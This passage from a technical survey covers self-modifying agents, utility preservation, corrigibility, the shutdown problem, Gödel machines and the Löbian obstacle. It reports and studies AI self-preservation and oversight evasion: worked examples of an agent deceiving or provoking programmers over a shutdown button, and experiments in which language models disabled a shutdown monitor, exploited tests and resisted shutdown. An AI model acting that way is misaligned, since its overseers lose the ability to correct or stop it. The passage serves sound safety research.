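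The rest of the proof is by induction over time steps. At the first step, $\pi_1$ acts optimally by assumption. Suppose $\pi_t$ acts optimally after $h$ and returns $(\check a,p)$, so that $\pi_{t+1}=\iota(p)$ takes over. Suppose also, contrary to the theorem, that $\pi_{t+1}$ would act suboptimally after some percept $e'$.

The agent could instead have chosen $(\check a,p_1)$, which performs the same world action and puts the original policy in control. By modification-independence, the percept probabilities and the immediate utilities are the same for both choices, so they cancel. The difference between the two Q-values is

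$$\gamma\sum_e\rho(e\mid\check h\check a)\Bigl[V_u^{\mathrm{re},\pi_1}(h(\check a,p_1)e)-V_u^{\mathrm{re},\pi_{t+1}}(h(\check a,p)e)\Bigr].$$

Because $\pi_1$ is optimal at every history, the first value in each bracket is $V^*(\check h\check ae)$, so no bracket is negative. The bracket for $e'$ is positive because $\pi_{t+1}$ acts suboptimally after $e'$. The belief gives every percept a probability above zero, so the sum is positive. Choosing $p_1$ would therefore have been strictly better than $p$, which contradicts the assumption that $\pi_t$ acted optimally. So $\pi_{t+1}$ acts optimally after every percept, and the same argument applies to the next step.

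The sum also gives the loss from choosing a bad successor. For example, the lever agent loses 0.162 by selecting "always left" instead of the switching policy. That loss arises only when the first pull fails, which has probability 0.5. If the probability of failure were one in a million, the loss would be about 0.0000003. A perfect maximiser would still choose the switching policy, but an agent with small errors in its estimates might not notice the difference. If the agent considered failure impossible, it would be indifferent to what its successor did after a failure.

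Everitt and colleagues consider their result more relevant to safety than Hibbard's because it shows that things cannot go wrong, while his shows only that they can go right. Their result also distinguishes realistic agents from ignorant ones, which may hand control to a useless successor even when following an optimal policy.

### What the theorem protects

The theorem holds only on-policy. Suppose the lever agent can select a policy $r$ whose second pull is left after a payout and right after a failure, whichever lever the agent pulled first. This is the best response after a first pull on the left and the worst after a first pull on the right. The action $(L,r)$ is worth 1.112, as much as any other action, so an optimal agent may choose it. The action $(R,r)$ is worth only 0.788, so no optimal agent chooses it. The fault in $r$ would matter to an agent that chose $(L,r)$ only if its arm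 slipped and pulled the right lever, which can't happen in the model.

The utility function can also change. Halving every utility leaves the ranking of policies the same, so an agent loses nothing by adopting $u/2$. It also loses nothing by adopting a function that gives utility 1 for acting as its best policy prescribes. The successor would pull the same levers without valuing payouts. The agent preserves behaviour that serves the original goal, so it can still accept harmless rewrites, such as the time-saving ones described earlier.

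Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows what each change would do to it, and they call learning about these effects an important next step. The language models in Gallego's whisky test lacked this knowledge on their first attempts, so the theorem does not cover agents in their position.

The theorem is also close to true by definition. Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well, because the realistic value is the measure of performance. The induction also shows that every successor acts optimally after every percept it may receive.

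*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists three requirements for a real agent to maximise this value. The agent must use a model to evaluate future scenarios by its current utility function, it must predict how changes affect its later policy, and its utility function must not itself favour changes. Model-free reinforcement learners, which estimate values without predicting what will happen, fail the first requirement. Learned utility functions may fail the third.

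Omohundro's self-referring utility function fails the third requirement too. The deterrent violates modification-independence in a different way, because the opponent's behaviour depends on which utility function the agent has installed. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) adds that deterrence is a motive for changing the function only if other agents can at least partially observe it. An AI that quickly became the most powerful agent in existence would probably not have this motive. The theorem does not cover the exception for memory, because storage uses no resources in the model.

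### Correcting a wrong utility function

An agent that protects its utility function also protects any mistakes in it. If the designers specified $u$ wrongly and want to replace it, a realistic agent will resist whenever the replacement would lower its expected $u$-utility. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with correction. Such an agent tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and creates only corrigible successors.

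They study a simple case, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent has one utility function if nobody presses the button and another, which rewards shutting down, if somebody does. Suppose the agent's work is worth 10 without a press, shutting down after a press is worth $c$, and the programmers press with probability 0.5. The agent then expects $5+0.5c$. It can lower the probability of a press to 0.1 by deceiving the programmers, but this reduces the value of its work to 9. Deception is worth $8.1+0.1c$, so the agent prefers it if $c$ is below 7.75. The agent could instead provoke the programmers into pressing with probability 0.9, which also reduces the value of its work to 9. This is worth $0.9+0.9c$, so the agent prefers it if $c$ is above 10.25.

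Soares and colleagues prove that such thresholds exist in general. They fix the simple case by setting $c$ to the highest utility available without a press, here 10. The agent then expects 10 whether or not anyone presses the button, so it has no reason to give anything up to influence the programmers. This approach is called utility indifference. Arbital's *Utility indifference* also requires that the agent want to preserve the button, even if it can modify itself.

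Indifference does not guarantee this. A successor that kept working after a press would lose utility, so the agent would reject it. But a successor that dismantled the button at no cost would also have an expected utility of 10, and an optimal agent may break this tie either way. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also notes that indifference does not ensure that an agent is honest or that its successors inherit its corrigibility.

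That paper instead gives the agent five separate utility functions in strict order of priority: deference to humans, preserving access to the off switch, truthfulness, low impact and, last, the task. Goal preservation is then an advantage, because the goal the agent protects includes deference. The approach relies on the definitions of deference and truthfulness having no gaps that the agent can exploit. Soares and colleagues had already raised this problem for deception, noting that an agent penalized for it could search for ways to mislead people that fall outside the definition.

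*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) changes how the agent scores its actions. Each action includes a choice to accept or reject updates to the agent's goal, and rejecting carries no penalty. Suppose a robot can walk straight to a target or first make a detour to disable its shutdown signal. Under the robot's original goal, walking straight scores 10 if the robot rejects updates and 5 if it accepts them, because someone may then shut it down on the way. The detour scores 9 either way, so a robot that has to accept updates will make the detour.

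The transformation scores each action as if the robot rejected updates, then adds a small bonus $\delta$ if it accepts them. Walking straight now scores 10 with rejection and $10+\delta$ with acceptance, while the detour scores at most $9+\delta$. The best choice is to walk straight and accept any shutdown request. The robot maximises only the score of its present action, so its discount factor is 0. In the proof above, $\gamma$ multiplies the whole loss from a bad successor, so with $\gamma=0$ that loss is zero. The robot still plans ahead because the score includes the long-run value of each action under the original goal.

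Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible and loses no performance before an update is requested, provided that the original goal does not value particular goals for their own sake. The performance result also assumes that the agent's goal affects the world only through its actions, much like modification-independence. In an experiment, three language models were given coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests, and a monitor would shut them down if it detected that they intended to do so. When told that they could disable the monitor, they did so in 73% of runs, compared with 1% when their instructions described the transformed goal. They still tried to exploit the tests about 92% of the time, so the transformation made them accept correction without improving the behaviour that needed correcting. The transformation also gives an agent no strict reason to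 avoid blocking updates when blocking would not reduce its performance, and its extension to successors assumes a known list of actions that create incorrigible agents.

Elliott Thornley proposes instead an agent with no preference between histories of different lengths, so that it gains nothing by prolonging its operation. Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that such an agent can perform much worse than an ordinary one. In a grid game that lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button, agents trained to have no preference between lengths aim for each length half the time. If two steps yield 1 coin and five steps yield 100, such an agent averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent gets 100.

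Thorstad also doubts that goal preservation leads agents to resist shutdown as generally as many authors assume. An agent's goals may include respect for human preferences, and an urgent request to shut down is evidence that continuing would cause harm. Such an agent could comply for the sake of its present goals, which is consistent with the theorem. The experimental results that Thorstad reviews are mixed. Of thirteen language models told of a shutdown during a series of maths problems, the three most capable resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Nothing harmful depended on the task, so the results are weak evidence about dangerous situations.

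### Learning what to value

Designers who cannot write down the right utility function may want the agent to learn it. Everitt and colleagues warn that if learning works by replacing the utility function, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn.

Suppose an agent will collect either a rock or a diamond, and considers it equally likely that the user wants either one. Its present utility function gives 1 for a rock and 0 for a diamond, but it is set to adopt whatever function the user specifies. Under its present function, a successor that listens to the user has an expected utility of 0.5 and one that ignores the user has an expected utility of 1, so the agent stops listening. If its utility function instead gives 1 for whatever the user wants, listening has an expected utility of 1 and ignoring the user 0.5. Learning then changes the agent's belief about what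 the user wants, but not its utility function.

The second design is the fixed but unknown reward function described earlier as a way to handle corrections. But Soares and colleagues point out that designers can also make mistakes in the rule the agent uses to learn that function. If they define the unknown goal as the internal satisfaction of all humans, the agent may try to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more. It would still resist being turned off, because people's objections do not change the definition. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites Carey's related result that an agent with a wrong prior about a human's values or rationality can remain incorrigible in this framework. It also describes Paul Christiano's more optimistic view that training which rewards deference could make corrigibility a stable, self-correcting trait, and concludes that no result yet decides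 between these views.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues offer another way to keep the target fixed. The agent pursues the reward function that the user would have installed if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, the safe policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would have asked for diamonds, so it collects diamonds. It cannot change this target by avoiding the user. It can learn to make such predictions from experience, so the designer does not need a theory of how corrections reflect what people want. However, it may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy. Both designs can also give an agent a reason to seek information by unwelcome means, such as forcefully interrogating the user.

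### Keeping an agent curious

An agent that maximises expected utility explores only when it expects exploring to increase its utility. With a bad prior, it may never test a mistaken belief. Leike and Hutter, for example, constructed priors that keep AIXI agents following arbitrary policies. Designers can force exploration by adding random actions, or by having the agent act for a while as if an environment drawn at random from its belief were the true one. Everitt and colleagues note that these methods typically lower expected utility, so a realistic agent may replace itself with a successor that doesn't use them.

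In the lever game, suppose the designer makes the agent choose its second lever by coin toss one time in ten. The chance of a payout on that pull falls from 0.68 to $0.9\times0.68+0.1\times0.5=0.662$, which lowers the value by $0.9\times0.018=0.0162$. The agent gains this amount by selecting the ordinary switching policy.

Hibbard suggests making exploration part of the agent's utility function. A training utility function rewards learning about the environment until step $M$, when a mature utility function replaces it. If these were separate functions, a realistic agent in training would try to prevent the switch. But a utility function can depend on the length of the history, so a designer can write both phases and the step at which they switch into a single function. The agent then has no reason to change the schedule.

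Hibbard also considers letting the agent set $M$ when its predictions become accurate enough. This could bring back the shutdown button problem, because an agent that expects more utility from one phase than the other has a reason to speed up or delay the switch.

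## Proving that a successor is at least as good

An optimal agent chooses good successors if it knows what each one would do. In practice, a successor is a program that may encounter far more histories than the agent could test it on. A proof can cover all these histories at once, just as a proof in arithmetic can cover infinitely many numbers. An agent could therefore refuse to change itself until it proves that the change is an improvement.

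### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes an agent that works this way. A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, such as a reinforcement learning algorithm, and a proof searcher that runs alongside it. The searcher looks for a program, called switchprog, and a proof that running it would be worthwhile. Switchprog may rewrite any of the machine's software, including the searcher. The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software, the rewards and whatever the designers know about the environment.

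The machine runs switchprog only after proving a statement that Schmidhuber calls the target theorem:

$$U\bigl[s(t_1)\oplus(\text{switchbit}=1),\,Env(t_1)\bigr]>U\bigl[s(t_1)\oplus(\text{switchbit}=0),\,Env(t_1)\bigr].$$

Here $s(t_1)$ and $Env(t_1)$ are the states of the machine and the environment at a time $t_1$ in the near future, and $U$ is the expected total reward from then on. The symbol $\oplus$ means overwriting one bit of the machine's state. The machine runs switchprog if the bit is 1 and carries on as before if it is 0.

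A machine that carries on keeps searching for other rewrites, so the right-hand side already includes the value of any better switchprog it might find later. This gives Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem, which states that if the axioms are consistent, running the present switchprog is worth more than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative.

Under the axioms, using computing time also reduces utility, so a Gödel machine can value the time-saving upgrades that make no difference in the turn-taking model. It doesn't need to calculate either utility exactly. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the moment it takes to make the change.

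A Gödel machine ignores every improvement that it cannot prove. A gate is a program that always halts and either accepts or rejects a proposed update. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that a gate that accepts only improvements must also reject some. Suppose a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on a test input and 0 otherwise, and the current program scores 0. A candidate can run the gate on itself, then output 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it, so the gate either accepts a candidate that is no improvement or rejects one that is.

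A gate that accepts a successor only with a proof in a sound system never accepts a worse one, but it rejects infinitely many that are at least as good. This is because some programs score 0 by never halting, and no sound proof system can prove that all of them never halt. A gate that judges only performance within a time limit can be exact, but it may miss losses that appear only after the limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of five updates that raises the timed score on ten tasks from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the program would eventually solve falls from 10 to 5. Some self-improving coding agents, such as those in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, test rewrites instead of requiring proofs.

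### A fallback policy and a proof checker

Fallenstein and Soares reduce the problem to a single choice. After a percept $e$, the agent takes an action $a$ with expected utility $EU(e,a)$. A fallback policy $\pi_{\mathrm{fb}}$ supplies a safe default action, such as doing nothing. A second program, the suggester, tries to find something better, but its designers don't fully trust it. It has to supply a proof along with each action it suggests, in a fixed theory $T$, of the target theorem

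$$EU(e,a)\geq EU(e,\pi_{\mathrm{fb}}(e)).$$

The agent checks the proof and takes the suggested action if the proof is valid, or the default action if it is not. As long as everything $T$ proves is true, the agent does at least as well as its fallback policy, however bad the suggester is. A natural choice for $T$ is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory.

Now suppose that $a$ is a self-modification that puts a successor $\pi'$ in control. Its expected utility is

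$$EU(e,a)=P'(*)\,EU'_*+\sum_{e'}P'(e')\,EU'(e',\pi'(e')),$$

where $P'(e')$ is the probability that the next percept is $e'$, and $EU'(e',a')$ is the expected utility if the successor then takes action $a'$. The symbol $*$ stands for a breakdown in which the agent no longer receives percepts and acts on them in the normal way, and $EU'_*$ is the expected utility in that case. As in the realistic value function, the successor's own choices determine what the change is worth.

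Let the successor have the same design, with its own suggester, its own fallback policy $\pi'_{\mathrm{fb}}$ and a theory $T'$. To approve the change, the agent can first prove that following the new fallback policy would be at least as good as following the old one. It then needs to prove that the successor does at least as well as its own fallback policy after every percept:

$$EU'(e',\pi'(e'))\geq EU'(e',\pi'_{\mathrm{fb}}(e')).$$

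For example, suppose the lever agent's fallback policy is "always left", which is worth 0.95. It considers pulling left and installing a successor with the same fallback policy. If the first pull fails, another pull on the left brings the total to $0.9\times0.32=0.288$ and a pull on the right brings it to $0.9\times0.68=0.612$. The new suggester might propose the right lever and prove that 0.612 is at least 0.288. If it proposes nothing, the successor pulls left. The change is therefore worth at least 0.95, and with a good suggester it is worth 1.112. (Fallenstein and Soares require utilities between 0 and 1, which we could get by dividing all these figures by 1.9.)

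The general argument has two cases. If the successor takes its default action, the inequality holds with equality. If it takes a suggested action, it has checked a proof in $T'$ that this action is at least as good as the default. To conclude that the action really is at least as good, the agent must prove in $T$ that

$$\forall e',a':\ \Box_{T'}\varphi(e',a')\rightarrow\varphi(e',a'),$$

where $\varphi(e',a')$ is the statement that $a'$ is at least as good as the default after $e'$, and $\Box_{T'}$ means "$T'$ proves that". This is the step that requires trust in the successor's proofs.

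An agent that could run its successor on every percept wouldn't need this step, because it could check each of the successor's proofs. This would be easy with two levers and one remaining pull. But an agent usually wants a successor that will work out things the agent itself has not. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) adopts the principle, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called Vingean, that a theory of trust between agents must allow for successors whose actions the original agent cannot predict.

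### Löb's theorem

In the simplest plan, the successor uses the same theory as the original agent, so $T'=T$. The agent then has to prove in $T$ that proofs in $T$ are reliable. Löb's theorem, from 1955, severely limits such proofs, because it shows that a theory can prove "if $S$ is provable, then $S$ is true" only for statements $S$ that it also proves.

The proof uses a sentence $L$ that means "if $T$ proves $L$, then $\varphi$". Gödel showed how to construct sentences that refer to themselves in this way. Suppose that $T$ proves $L$. Then $T$ also proves that it proves $L$, because checking a proof is a finite calculation. Together these two results give $\varphi$. So if $L$ is provable, $\varphi$ is provable too, and $T$ is strong enough to prove this:

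$$\Box_T L\rightarrow\Box_T\varphi.$$

By assumption, $T$ also proves $\Box_T\varphi\rightarrow\varphi$. Combining the two gives $\Box_T L\rightarrow\varphi$, which is what $L$ means. So $T$ proves $L$, and by the first part of the argument it proves $\varphi$.

An agent that trusts its own proofs without restriction assumes $\Box_T\varphi\rightarrow\varphi$ for every statement $\varphi$, including $0=1$. By Löb's theorem, its theory then proves $0=1$, and from a contradiction it can prove anything. Even if the agent limits this trust to comparisons between actions, Löb's theorem still yields a proof that every action is at least as good as the default. After a payout from the left lever, for example, the agent could prove that switching to the right lever, for a total of 1.288, is at least as good as staying on the left, for a total of 1.612.

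An agent that uses ordinary ZFC avoids this error, but it cannot complete the argument for its successor. It may have to reject a successor whose only difference is a slightly better suggester, even though its designers can see that the change is safe. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this problem the Löbian obstacle in their 2013 paper on "tiling" agents. An agent tiles if it is content to create successors that share its important properties, so these properties repeat over time like tiles on a floor.

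Fallenstein and Soares argue that Gödel machines face the same obstacle. To prove that a rewrite is strictly better than carrying on, a Gödel machine must put an upper limit on what it would achieve by carrying on. But it cannot prove that its axioms are consistent. If they were inconsistent, its checker could accept any rewrite, and the searcher might happen to suggest the best possible one. The machine cannot rule this out, so it cannot prove that the rewrite it is considering is strictly better.

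Some rewrites avoid this difficulty. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a machine begins with a long, unrewarded set-up phase, although it could get the maximum reward by repeatedly pressing a lever. Starting to press the lever immediately is better than anything a later rewrite could achieve, whether or not the axioms are consistent.

Real agents can search only for proofs of limited length, but this doesn't automatically protect them from Löb's theorem. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) states a bounded version of it. Suppose a theory proves, for every sufficiently large budget $k$, that a statement about $k$ is true if it has a proof within budget $k$. Then, for every large enough $k$, the theory proves the statement within that budget. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists as an open problem how much longer the proof of the conclusion must be than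 the proof of the assumption, so we don't know whether the bounded version would affect an agent with a realistic budget.

### The procrastination paradox

Suppose an agent wants a button to be pressed at some point and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it faces the same choice again with the same code. Its fallback policy is to press.

If the agent trusts its own proofs, it can reason that after waiting, it will either press the button at the next step or have a proof that the button will be pressed even if it waits again. It concludes that the button gets pressed in both cases, so waiting now is as good as pressing now. The agent waits, and the same reasoning applies at every later step, so it never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

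The agent with inconsistent discounting described earlier also kept putting off its reward, but it did so because its preferences changed from step to step. Here the preferences stay the same, and the agent keeps waiting because it trusts its future proofs. An agent that uses ordinary ZFC cannot complete the argument for waiting, so it presses the button instead. In this case the Löbian obstacle prevents a mistake, and any way around the obstacle must avoid bringing the paradox back. A probabilistic system by Paul Christiano and others, intended to avoid the obstacle, turned out to have almost the same paradox.

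A commenter on *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* objects that the reasoning is a recursion with no base case. If there is a last step, the agent has to press the button by then, and at every earlier step it is right to expect that it will. A deadline removes the paradox, but it doesn't make unrestricted self-trust safe. The proof of Löb's theorem doesn't involve time, so a theory that assumes all its own proofs are reliable is inconsistent even if the agent has only one step left.

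### Descending theories

An agent can avoid the problem if its successor uses a weaker theory. Start with $T_0=\mathrm{ZFC}$, and let $T_{n+1}$ be $T_n$ together with the axioms

$$\forall k:\ \Box_{T_n}\varphi(k)\rightarrow\varphi(k)$$

for every formula $\varphi$. An agent that uses $T_7$ can prove that proofs in $T_6$ are reliable, so it can approve a successor that uses $T_6$. That successor can approve one that uses $T_5$, and so on. After seven rewrites, the agent uses $T_0$ and can't approve any further rewrites by this argument.

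This method works for every kind of statement, and all the theories are consistent under a standard assumption about large infinite sets. But each successor can prove less than the agent that created it. The designers must also decide in advance how many rewrites to allow, and starting from $T_{1000}$ only raises that limit.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered an infinite sequence of theories, each of which adds to PA, the standard axioms of arithmetic, the assumption that proofs in the next theory are reliable. Although this definition is circular, Stiennon explains in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* that exactly one sequence satisfies it. An agent using one of these theories can approve a successor that uses the next, so the chain of successors never has to end. However, the theories are consistent but unsound, meaning they prove some false statements.

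Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, constructs a sequence without this defect. Let $\psi(n)$ be the statement that the number $n$ does not encode a ZFC proof of a contradiction, and let $\mathrm{Con}(T)$ be the statement that $T$ is consistent. The theories are

$$T_n=\mathrm{PA}+\bigl[\psi(n)\rightarrow\mathrm{Con}(T_{n+1})\bigr].$$

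If ZFC is consistent, $\psi(n)$ is true for every $n$, and PA can prove it for any particular $n$ by decoding the number. So each $T_n$ proves that $T_{n+1}$ is consistent.

To prove that the theories themselves are consistent, Fallenstein first supposes, within ZFC, that ZFC is inconsistent. Let $n$ be the smallest number that encodes a contradiction. Then $\psi(n)$ is false, so $T_n$ adds nothing to PA. $T_{n-1}$ amounts to PA plus the consistency of PA, $T_{n-2}$ adds the consistency of that theory, and so on back to $T_0$. ZFC proves that all of these are consistent. It therefore proves that if $T_0$ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent. If $T_0$ really were inconsistent, ZFC could verify this and so prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's second theorem only an inconsistent theory can do. So if ZFC is consistent, $T_0$ is too. The later theories are also consistent, since a contradiction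 in any of them would produce one in the theory before it.

If an agent can prove that the next theory is consistent, it can trust that theory's proofs of statements that a finite calculation could refute. Suppose $T_{n+1}$ proves "at every time $t$, the world has not been destroyed". If this were false, a calculation could find the time of the destruction, and $T_{n+1}$ would prove that too, making it inconsistent. The argument requires a computable world. It doesn't work for "someone eventually presses the button", because waiting for any finite time can't refute that statement.

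A comparison of expected utilities can be put into this form if the agent discounts the future. Let $EU_t(a)$ be the expected utility $t$ steps ahead if the agent now takes action $a$, and let $b$ be the default action. Then $a$ is at least as good as $b$ exactly when, for all $m$ and $n$,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{m}\gamma^t EU_t(a)+\sum_{t=m+1}^{\infty}\gamma^t\ \geq\ \sum_{t=0}^{n}\gamma^t EU_t(b).$$

The left side uses the best possible outcome for $a$ after step $m$, and the right side uses the worst possible outcome for $b$ after step $n$. If the comparison is false, the inequality fails once $m$ and $n$ are large enough. Suppose $a$ gives 0.4 at every step, $b$ gives 0.5, and $\gamma=0.9$. At $m=n=22$, the left side is about 4.53 and the right side is about 4.56, so a calculation covering 23 steps shows that $a$ is worse. Fallenstein and Soares use this form of the target theorem to let an agent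 approve an unlimited series of rewrites.

One measure of a theory's strength is an ordinal number, and from some point on, the theories in Fallenstein's sequence also all have the same ordinal. However, PA cannot prove the single statement that every theory in the sequence proves the next one consistent. So an agent can approve its next successor, but it cannot use PA to prove in advance that the approvals will continue forever. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, recount an earlier theorem that this limitation applies to every computable sequence of consistent theories that extend PA.

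There is a computable sequence of theories in which each theory proves that the next is 1-consistent, meaning that the next theory's proofs are reliable for statements such as "for every request, there is a time at which the agent answers it" and "someone eventually presses the button". Each theory in the sequence is in fact 1-consistent, so if one proves that someone will press the button, someone will.

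But Fedor Pakhomov and James Walsh proved that no such sequence exists for 2-consistency, which would also cover statements like "after some date, the agent never causes harm". Łełyk and Walsh show that more complicated sequences can have this property under some definitions, but no program could list their theories. A program that approves its own successors therefore must limit how many rewrites it accepts, trust only some kinds of statement, or use theories that prove falsehoods.

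### Trust based on probabilities

Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent might therefore be able to trust its successor's judgement without proving it correct. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the Löbian obstacle as ruling out full certification of a successor, and gives up exact self-verification.

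*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that have not yet been proved or refuted. A logical inductor revises these probabilities as more theorems are proved and it has more time to compute. Its defining property is, roughly, that no efficiently computable betting strategy can make unlimited profits from its probabilities while risking only a limited amount.

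A logical inductor comes to trust its future beliefs. Even if it now assigns a statement a low probability, its current probability for the statement is roughly 95% or more conditional on its later assigning the statement a probability above 95%.

The exceptions are paradoxical sentences, such as "my future probability for this sentence will be below 0.5". Conditional on the future probability being exactly 0.5, the inductor gives the sentence a very low probability, because the sentence would then be false. Conditional on the future probability being extremely close to 0.5, it gives the sentence a probability of about 0.5. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that the self-trust property uses future beliefs only to a limited precision.

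To approve a successor, an agent must trust its future beliefs and also expect it to make good choices. Demski and colleagues therefore study agents that maximise expected utility. These agents follow updateless decision theory, under which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it received its percepts.

In one version, the agent chooses its whole policy in a single calculation. If only outward behaviour affects utility, no self-modification can be strictly better than behaving the same way without it. This closely resembles the result of Everitt and colleagues that every self-modifying policy matches an ordinary one. Demski and colleagues find this version unsatisfying because the agent never has to trust a later calculation.

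In the other version, the agent makes each choice separately. A self-modification that forces a particular action later is worth the same as behaving identically now and then choosing that action later. That cannot be worth more than the best possible pair of actions, one now and one later. If the agent expects its later choice to be as good as the later action in that pair, it loses nothing by leaving the choice open. So it never strictly prefers the self-modification, though it might be indifferent to it.

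The proof needs strong assumptions. Each self-modification can change the agent's response to only one situation. The agent must also expect its separate choices to be coordinated, and this assumption can fail. Suppose an agent chooses between a red and a green button twice, with no memory of the first choice when it makes the second. It gets \$10 for choosing green both times, \$5 for choosing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the probability that it chooses red the other time is above two thirds, it chooses red, even though choosing green twice would pay more. Such an agent would have a reason to modify itself.

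The most demanding assumption is that the agent's estimate of the value of its later choice is at least as high as the value of the best option, even if it doesn't yet know which option that is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and they admit that the assumption almost violates the Vingean principle. Logical induction might supply more realistic estimates, but a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. Attempts to combine logical induction with updateless decision theory have not yet produced a tiling theorem.

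An unsigned working note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes the assumption. If the agent underestimates its later choice by at most $\varepsilon$, then it never rates a self-modification more than $\varepsilon$ above the best alternative. Under further conditions on how the agent learns, the average error over many decisions shrinks to zero. This still allows occasional large errors, and a single one could lead an agent to replace itself permanently with a worse successor. Demski and colleagues point out that an agent cannot fully learn how good a permanent change is, because it never finishes observing the consequences.

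## When the agent can only estimate the value of a change

The theorem that an optimal agent chooses good successors applies to agents that compare exact values. Real agents have to approximate these values, because their beliefs and goals contain errors and they have limited time to compute. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, prove that nearly optimal agents choose nearly optimal successors for some kinds of error but not for others.

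### Four kinds of error

They use the model of Everitt and colleagues and measure an agent's loss at step $t$ as the difference between the value the agent could still achieve from that step on and the value it will achieve. This loss is not discounted back to the start of the run.

| Imperfection | Size of the error | Largest loss at step $t$ | Example with $\gamma=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suboptimal choice | The agent's first choice is worth up to $\varepsilon$ less than the best one | $\min\bigl(\varepsilon/\gamma^{t-1},\,1/(1-\gamma)\bigr)$ | $\varepsilon=0.1$: 0.1 at step 1, 10 at step 45 |
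| Wrong utility function | Each utility is off by up to $\varepsilon$ | $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ | $\varepsilon=0.01$: 0.2 at every step |
| Wrong belief | The probability of any set of percepts is off by up to $\varepsilon$ | $\frac{2}{1-\gamma}-\frac{2}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}$ | $\varepsilon=0.01$: 1.65 at every step |
| Wrong discount factor | The agent uses $\gamma$ instead of a larger $\gamma^*$ | About $\frac{2(\gamma^*)^n-1}{1-\gamma^*}$, where $\gamma^n=\tfrac12$ | $\gamma^*=0.95$: 8.5 at every step |

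The highest possible value is 10 in the first three examples and 20 in the last. (Tětek and colleagues include the utility of the present history in a policy's value. Without it, the bound for a wrong belief is larger by a factor of $1/\gamma$, or 1.83 in the example.) If an agent has several of these imperfections, the bounds add up.

### How a small error of choice can grow

The bound for suboptimal choice has a short proof. Suppose the policy in control at step $t$ loses $\delta$ on average compared with the best policy from there. Discounted to the start of the run, this loss is $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$. The agent's first choice is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, so $\gamma^{t-1}\delta\leq\varepsilon$, and therefore $\delta\leq\varepsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$.

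The button-pressing agent can reach this bound. Pressing has utility 1 and resting has utility 0. Suppose each policy selects the next, the first 44 policies press, and all later ones rest. This chain is worth $10\,(1-0.9^{44})$, only 0.097 less than pressing forever, so an agent with $\varepsilon=0.1$ may choose it. Measured from the current step, the loss grows to 0.98 by step 23 and to 10 by step 45, because from then on the agent never presses again.

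Heavier discounting makes the decline faster. An error of 1% of the highest possible value can grow to 100% in 44 steps if $\gamma=0.9$, and in 7 steps if $\gamma=0.5$.

The bound holds only on average over percepts, and an unlucky agent can lose everything much sooner. In an example adapted from Tětek and colleagues, a rare first percept occurs with probability 0.01, and the agent selects a successor that gets no utility after that percept. With $\gamma=0.9$, the expected loss is $0.01\times0.9\times10=0.09$, so an agent with $\varepsilon=0.1$ may accept this successor. Setting $\varepsilon=0$ rules out such losses and recovers the theorem of Everitt and colleagues.

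The decline doesn't require self-modification, because a single policy that presses 44 times and then rests has the same losses. The relevant comparison is with an agent that stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best value at every history, for instance because it keeps running the same careful decision procedure. Self-modification can replace that procedure with a worse one, and the present agent heavily discounts the resulting loss.

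Whether this matters depends on why the agent discounts. If the designer wants to maximize discounted utility, the agent never loses more than $\varepsilon$ by that standard. But a designer may use a discount factor only because planning far ahead is computationally hard, and may care about step 45 as much as step 1. Tětek and colleagues also assume that nobody corrects the agent, and they study the worst case. They do not claim that a typical agent would decline this fast.

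### Why errors of knowledge do not grow

An agent with a wrong utility function, belief or discount factor can still optimise perfectly by its own standards. Let $\hat V$ be the agent's estimate of a policy's value and $V$ the correct value, and suppose they never differ by more than $\eta$. If $\pi$ is the best policy by the agent's estimate and $\sigma$ is the best policy in fact, then

$$V^{\sigma}(h)-\eta\;\leq\;\hat V^{\sigma}(h)\;\leq\;\hat V^{\pi}(h)\;\leq\;V^{\pi}(h)+\eta.$$

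The agent therefore loses at most $2\eta$. Self-modification does not change this bound, because every successor the agent selects is also optimal by the agent's own standards. The error stays the same from one successor to the next.

For example, suppose one action has utility 1 and another has utility 0.98, but the agent estimates both at 0.99. It may always take the worse action, losing 0.02 at each step and 0.2 in total.

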